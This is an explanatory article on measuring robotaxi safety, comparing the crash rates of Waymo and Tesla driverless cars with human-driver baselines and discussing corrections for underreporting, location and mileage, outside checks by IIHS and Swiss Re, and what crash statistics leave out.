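Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, and the first cars without a safety monitor followed in January 2026. By November, Tesla was running cars with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though its Bay Area cars still had safety drivers. Since September, the fleet has included the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. By late October, Texas had authorized 811 Teslas for driverless operation, less than a tenth of one percent of the million Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without supervision by then.

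### Building a human baseline

Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has a much longer record. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. Its service is "Level 4" on the car industry's scale, meaning the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

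Researchers compare crashes per million miles rather than total crashes, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its driving improves. Waymo's human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways.

The human baseline counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile.

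Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each county. Dense areas have more crashes per mile, and robotaxis spend more time in them than the average driver does. If Waymo drives a tenth of its miles in one neighborhood, the human crash rate there gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

The last correction is for crashes that nobody reports. Waymo has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about any crash in which someone claims to have been hurt. Human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. If *r* is the police-reported rate, the corrected rate is

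*r* / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47*r*

Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers with or without the correction, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

### Waymo's results

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. They found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since used the same methods to update the figures with almost five times as many miles, but the update has not been peer-reviewed.

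| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's percentages and its totals of crashes avoided. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they cover chance but not mistakes in the baseline. The first row is also the most sensitive to missing cases, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

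The gains vary widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections over the same distance, while Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures were 93 for human drivers and 7 for Waymo, and for single-vehicle crashes they were 72 and 2. The gap was smaller for rear-end collisions with injuries, at 169 and 88.

Rear-end collisions therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from people. Waymo's cars still have fewer rear-end collisions per mile than people do, so the larger share doesn't mean they are more prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators, also explains that a type of crash that falls by less than the total becomes a larger share of it. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include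 companies that publish none, but it cannot show whether any of them crash less often than people.

### Checks from outside Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard.

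Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. It may be larger still, because many people don't report crashes they should. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results that vary by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, it had 4% more, from a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco is for injury crashes, covers a longer period, and uses a baseline weighted toward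 the streets where Waymo drives. The 35% and 90% figures therefore do not contradict each other, but the gap between them shows how much a city's result can depend on the method.

Insurance claims provide another check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Swiss Re is less independent here than IIHS because Waymo took part in the work, and two of the six people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re study also co-wrote Waymo's 2025 paper.

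Even IIHS relied on Waymo for mileage data, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. IIHS also warned that reading every crash description by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

### When the comparison does not match

Waymo's own data show how much the choice of human baseline matters. Its injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the rates for human drivers are 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo's reductions of 71% and 90% differ mainly because of this gap between the human rates. Comparing its Phoenix cars with San Francisco's drivers would give a reduction of 92%, while comparing its San Francisco cars with Phoenix's drivers would give 66%.

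A mismatched comparison made Tesla's robotaxis look worse in early 2026. Jacobs reported that they had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, even with safety monitors on board. Human drivers had one crash every 500,000 miles, which suggested that Tesla's cars were about nine times as dangerous, but the human figure counted only crashes reported to the police.

That multiple is too high for two reasons. First, Tesla has to report minor collisions that a person would not report to the police. If 22% of its crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS data, about two of the nine would count. The real share could be higher, because NHTSA dropped some of the most trivial incidents from its reporting rules in 2025. Second, the human figure appears to count crashes instead of vehicles. According to Waymo, 10.5 million vehicles crashed over 3.2 trillion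 miles in the United States in 2022, or one every 304,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.6 police-reported crashes over the distance Tesla drove.

The difference between two crashes and 1.6 is too small to be evidence either way. Jacobs also gave a human rate of one crash every 200,000 miles, adjusted for underreporting. That rate implies 2.5 crashes, still far fewer than Tesla's nine. Tesla's cars may well have been worse than human drivers in 2025, but a national average for all roads is a poor standard for city streets in Austin.

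Headlines about Cybercab crashes combined driverless cars with supervised test cars. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covered eight crashes in the two months after the service began. Only four involved driverless cars, according to NHTSA data cited in Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. All four happened at under five miles per hour and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, one of which was traveling at 53 miles per hour in Philadelphia. Both crashes with reported injuries involved test cars, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the test-car crashes as confidential business information.

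Tesla has made comparisons that favor itself. In July 2026, its AI chief said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is not a category in crash statistics. Even if it meant a crash that set off an airbag, the distance was too short to show much. Human drivers in Waymo's part of Austin have 2.32 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about 0.9 crashes on average over 380,000 miles, and a 41% chance of having none.

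Tesla claims that cars using its Full Self-Driving software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In the critical blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) disputes the method and reports that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven. A person has to supervise the software, so Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together. More than half of the miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer, so a fair human baseline would need the same mix of roads.

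### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths matter most but are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without providing enough data. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

*e*^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate. Since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, the fleet needs

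*n* = 3 / *r*

miles without a death. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, just short of 275 million. Its total through March, published in June, was more than 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The company says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July and had probably passed 350 million by December.

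That is not conclusive, because the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries. The company says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths on their own. With one death, a fleet would need about 430 million miles to pass the same test, and with two, about 570 million.

The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the rate would have a 55% chance. Failing would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were dangerous.

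A national death rate has the same weakness as a national crash rate. Waymo found, in research described by Autonomous Vehicle International, that human drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. If the road death rate in a fleet's cities were half the national rate, the fleet would need twice as many miles for the comparison. At Waymo's current pace, even 275 million miles take well over a year, and the company keeps changing its software. Waymo combines the results from all versions, so a good total cannot rule out a fault in the newest one.

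Tesla is far from able to run this test. In 3.3 million miles, drivers with the national death rate would have a 96% chance of causing no deaths. Serious injuries are more frequent, so Waymo can already report a clear difference in them.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and its main cities get almost no snow. The baseline also does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are.

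Some of Waymo's cars are empty, on their way to a passenger or a charging station. Because they have nobody inside to hurt, they could lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbags fell by the same 82%. That is a good answer, since the two figures would be unlikely to match if empty cars explained the drop in injuries and something else explained the drop in airbag crashes.

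Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. In October 2026, NHTSA was investigating allegations that Tesla's robotaxis ignored lower speed limits near schools. It had also opened an audit in September of Tesla's claim that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. A car may illegally pass school buses many times before a child steps out, so regulators have good reason to act before crash data are available.

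Both companies also use remote workers. Waymo's can supply information about a confusing scene when the car requests it, but the software keeps driving. Tesla's can drive the car themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In one, the operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence, and in the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at about nine miles per hour. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's newest reports.

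Whether a remote worker helped to prevent a crash makes no difference to a pedestrian, but it matters when testing the claim that AI can drive. Companies could record how often each car needs help per thousand miles, and what kind of help, but Waymo's crash figures do not include this.

### Safer here, or as good as people?

The five questions that apply to any human-level claim have unusually clear answers for Waymo.

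| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety data | Waymo's cars, with remote help | Surface streets, no snow | All drivers in the same areas | Robotaxi service in five areas | Waymo, from crash reports to NHTSA |
| IIHS | Waymo's cars, 2021–2024 | Driverless, four cities | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | Robotaxi service | IIHS |
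| Swiss Re | Waymo's cars | 25 million miles | Insured drivers, including those in newer cars | Robotaxi service | Swiss Re, with Waymo |
| Tesla's July claim | Tesla's robotaxis | 380,000 miles, no safety monitor | Nobody | Robotaxi service | Tesla |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the same places. The comparison group is all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, a bar that Streetsblog USA called "way too low" in its headline. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. In Waymo's own simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are weaker evidence than the cars' record on real roads.

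The average driver is still the right baseline for deciding whether robotaxis make a city safer, since robotaxis replace trips that ordinary people would have driven. It is less suitable for judging whether the software drives as well as people do. A licensed driver can go from Phoenix to Minneapolis in January, on freeways and in snow, without asking for help. No car on the market can drive itself in all conditions, and Waymo's results come from places and roads that the company chose.

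A very cautious car can be safe without driving well. Engadget reported that a Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a Tesla robotaxi trip that would normally take 20 minutes, and that other passengers had to get out 15 minutes from their destinations. Trips like these count as successes in crash statistics. To test whether robotaxis drive as well as people, researchers could assign the same randomly chosen trips to robotaxis and human taxi drivers, in all weather, and record how many crashed, how many reached the right place, and how many arrived on time.
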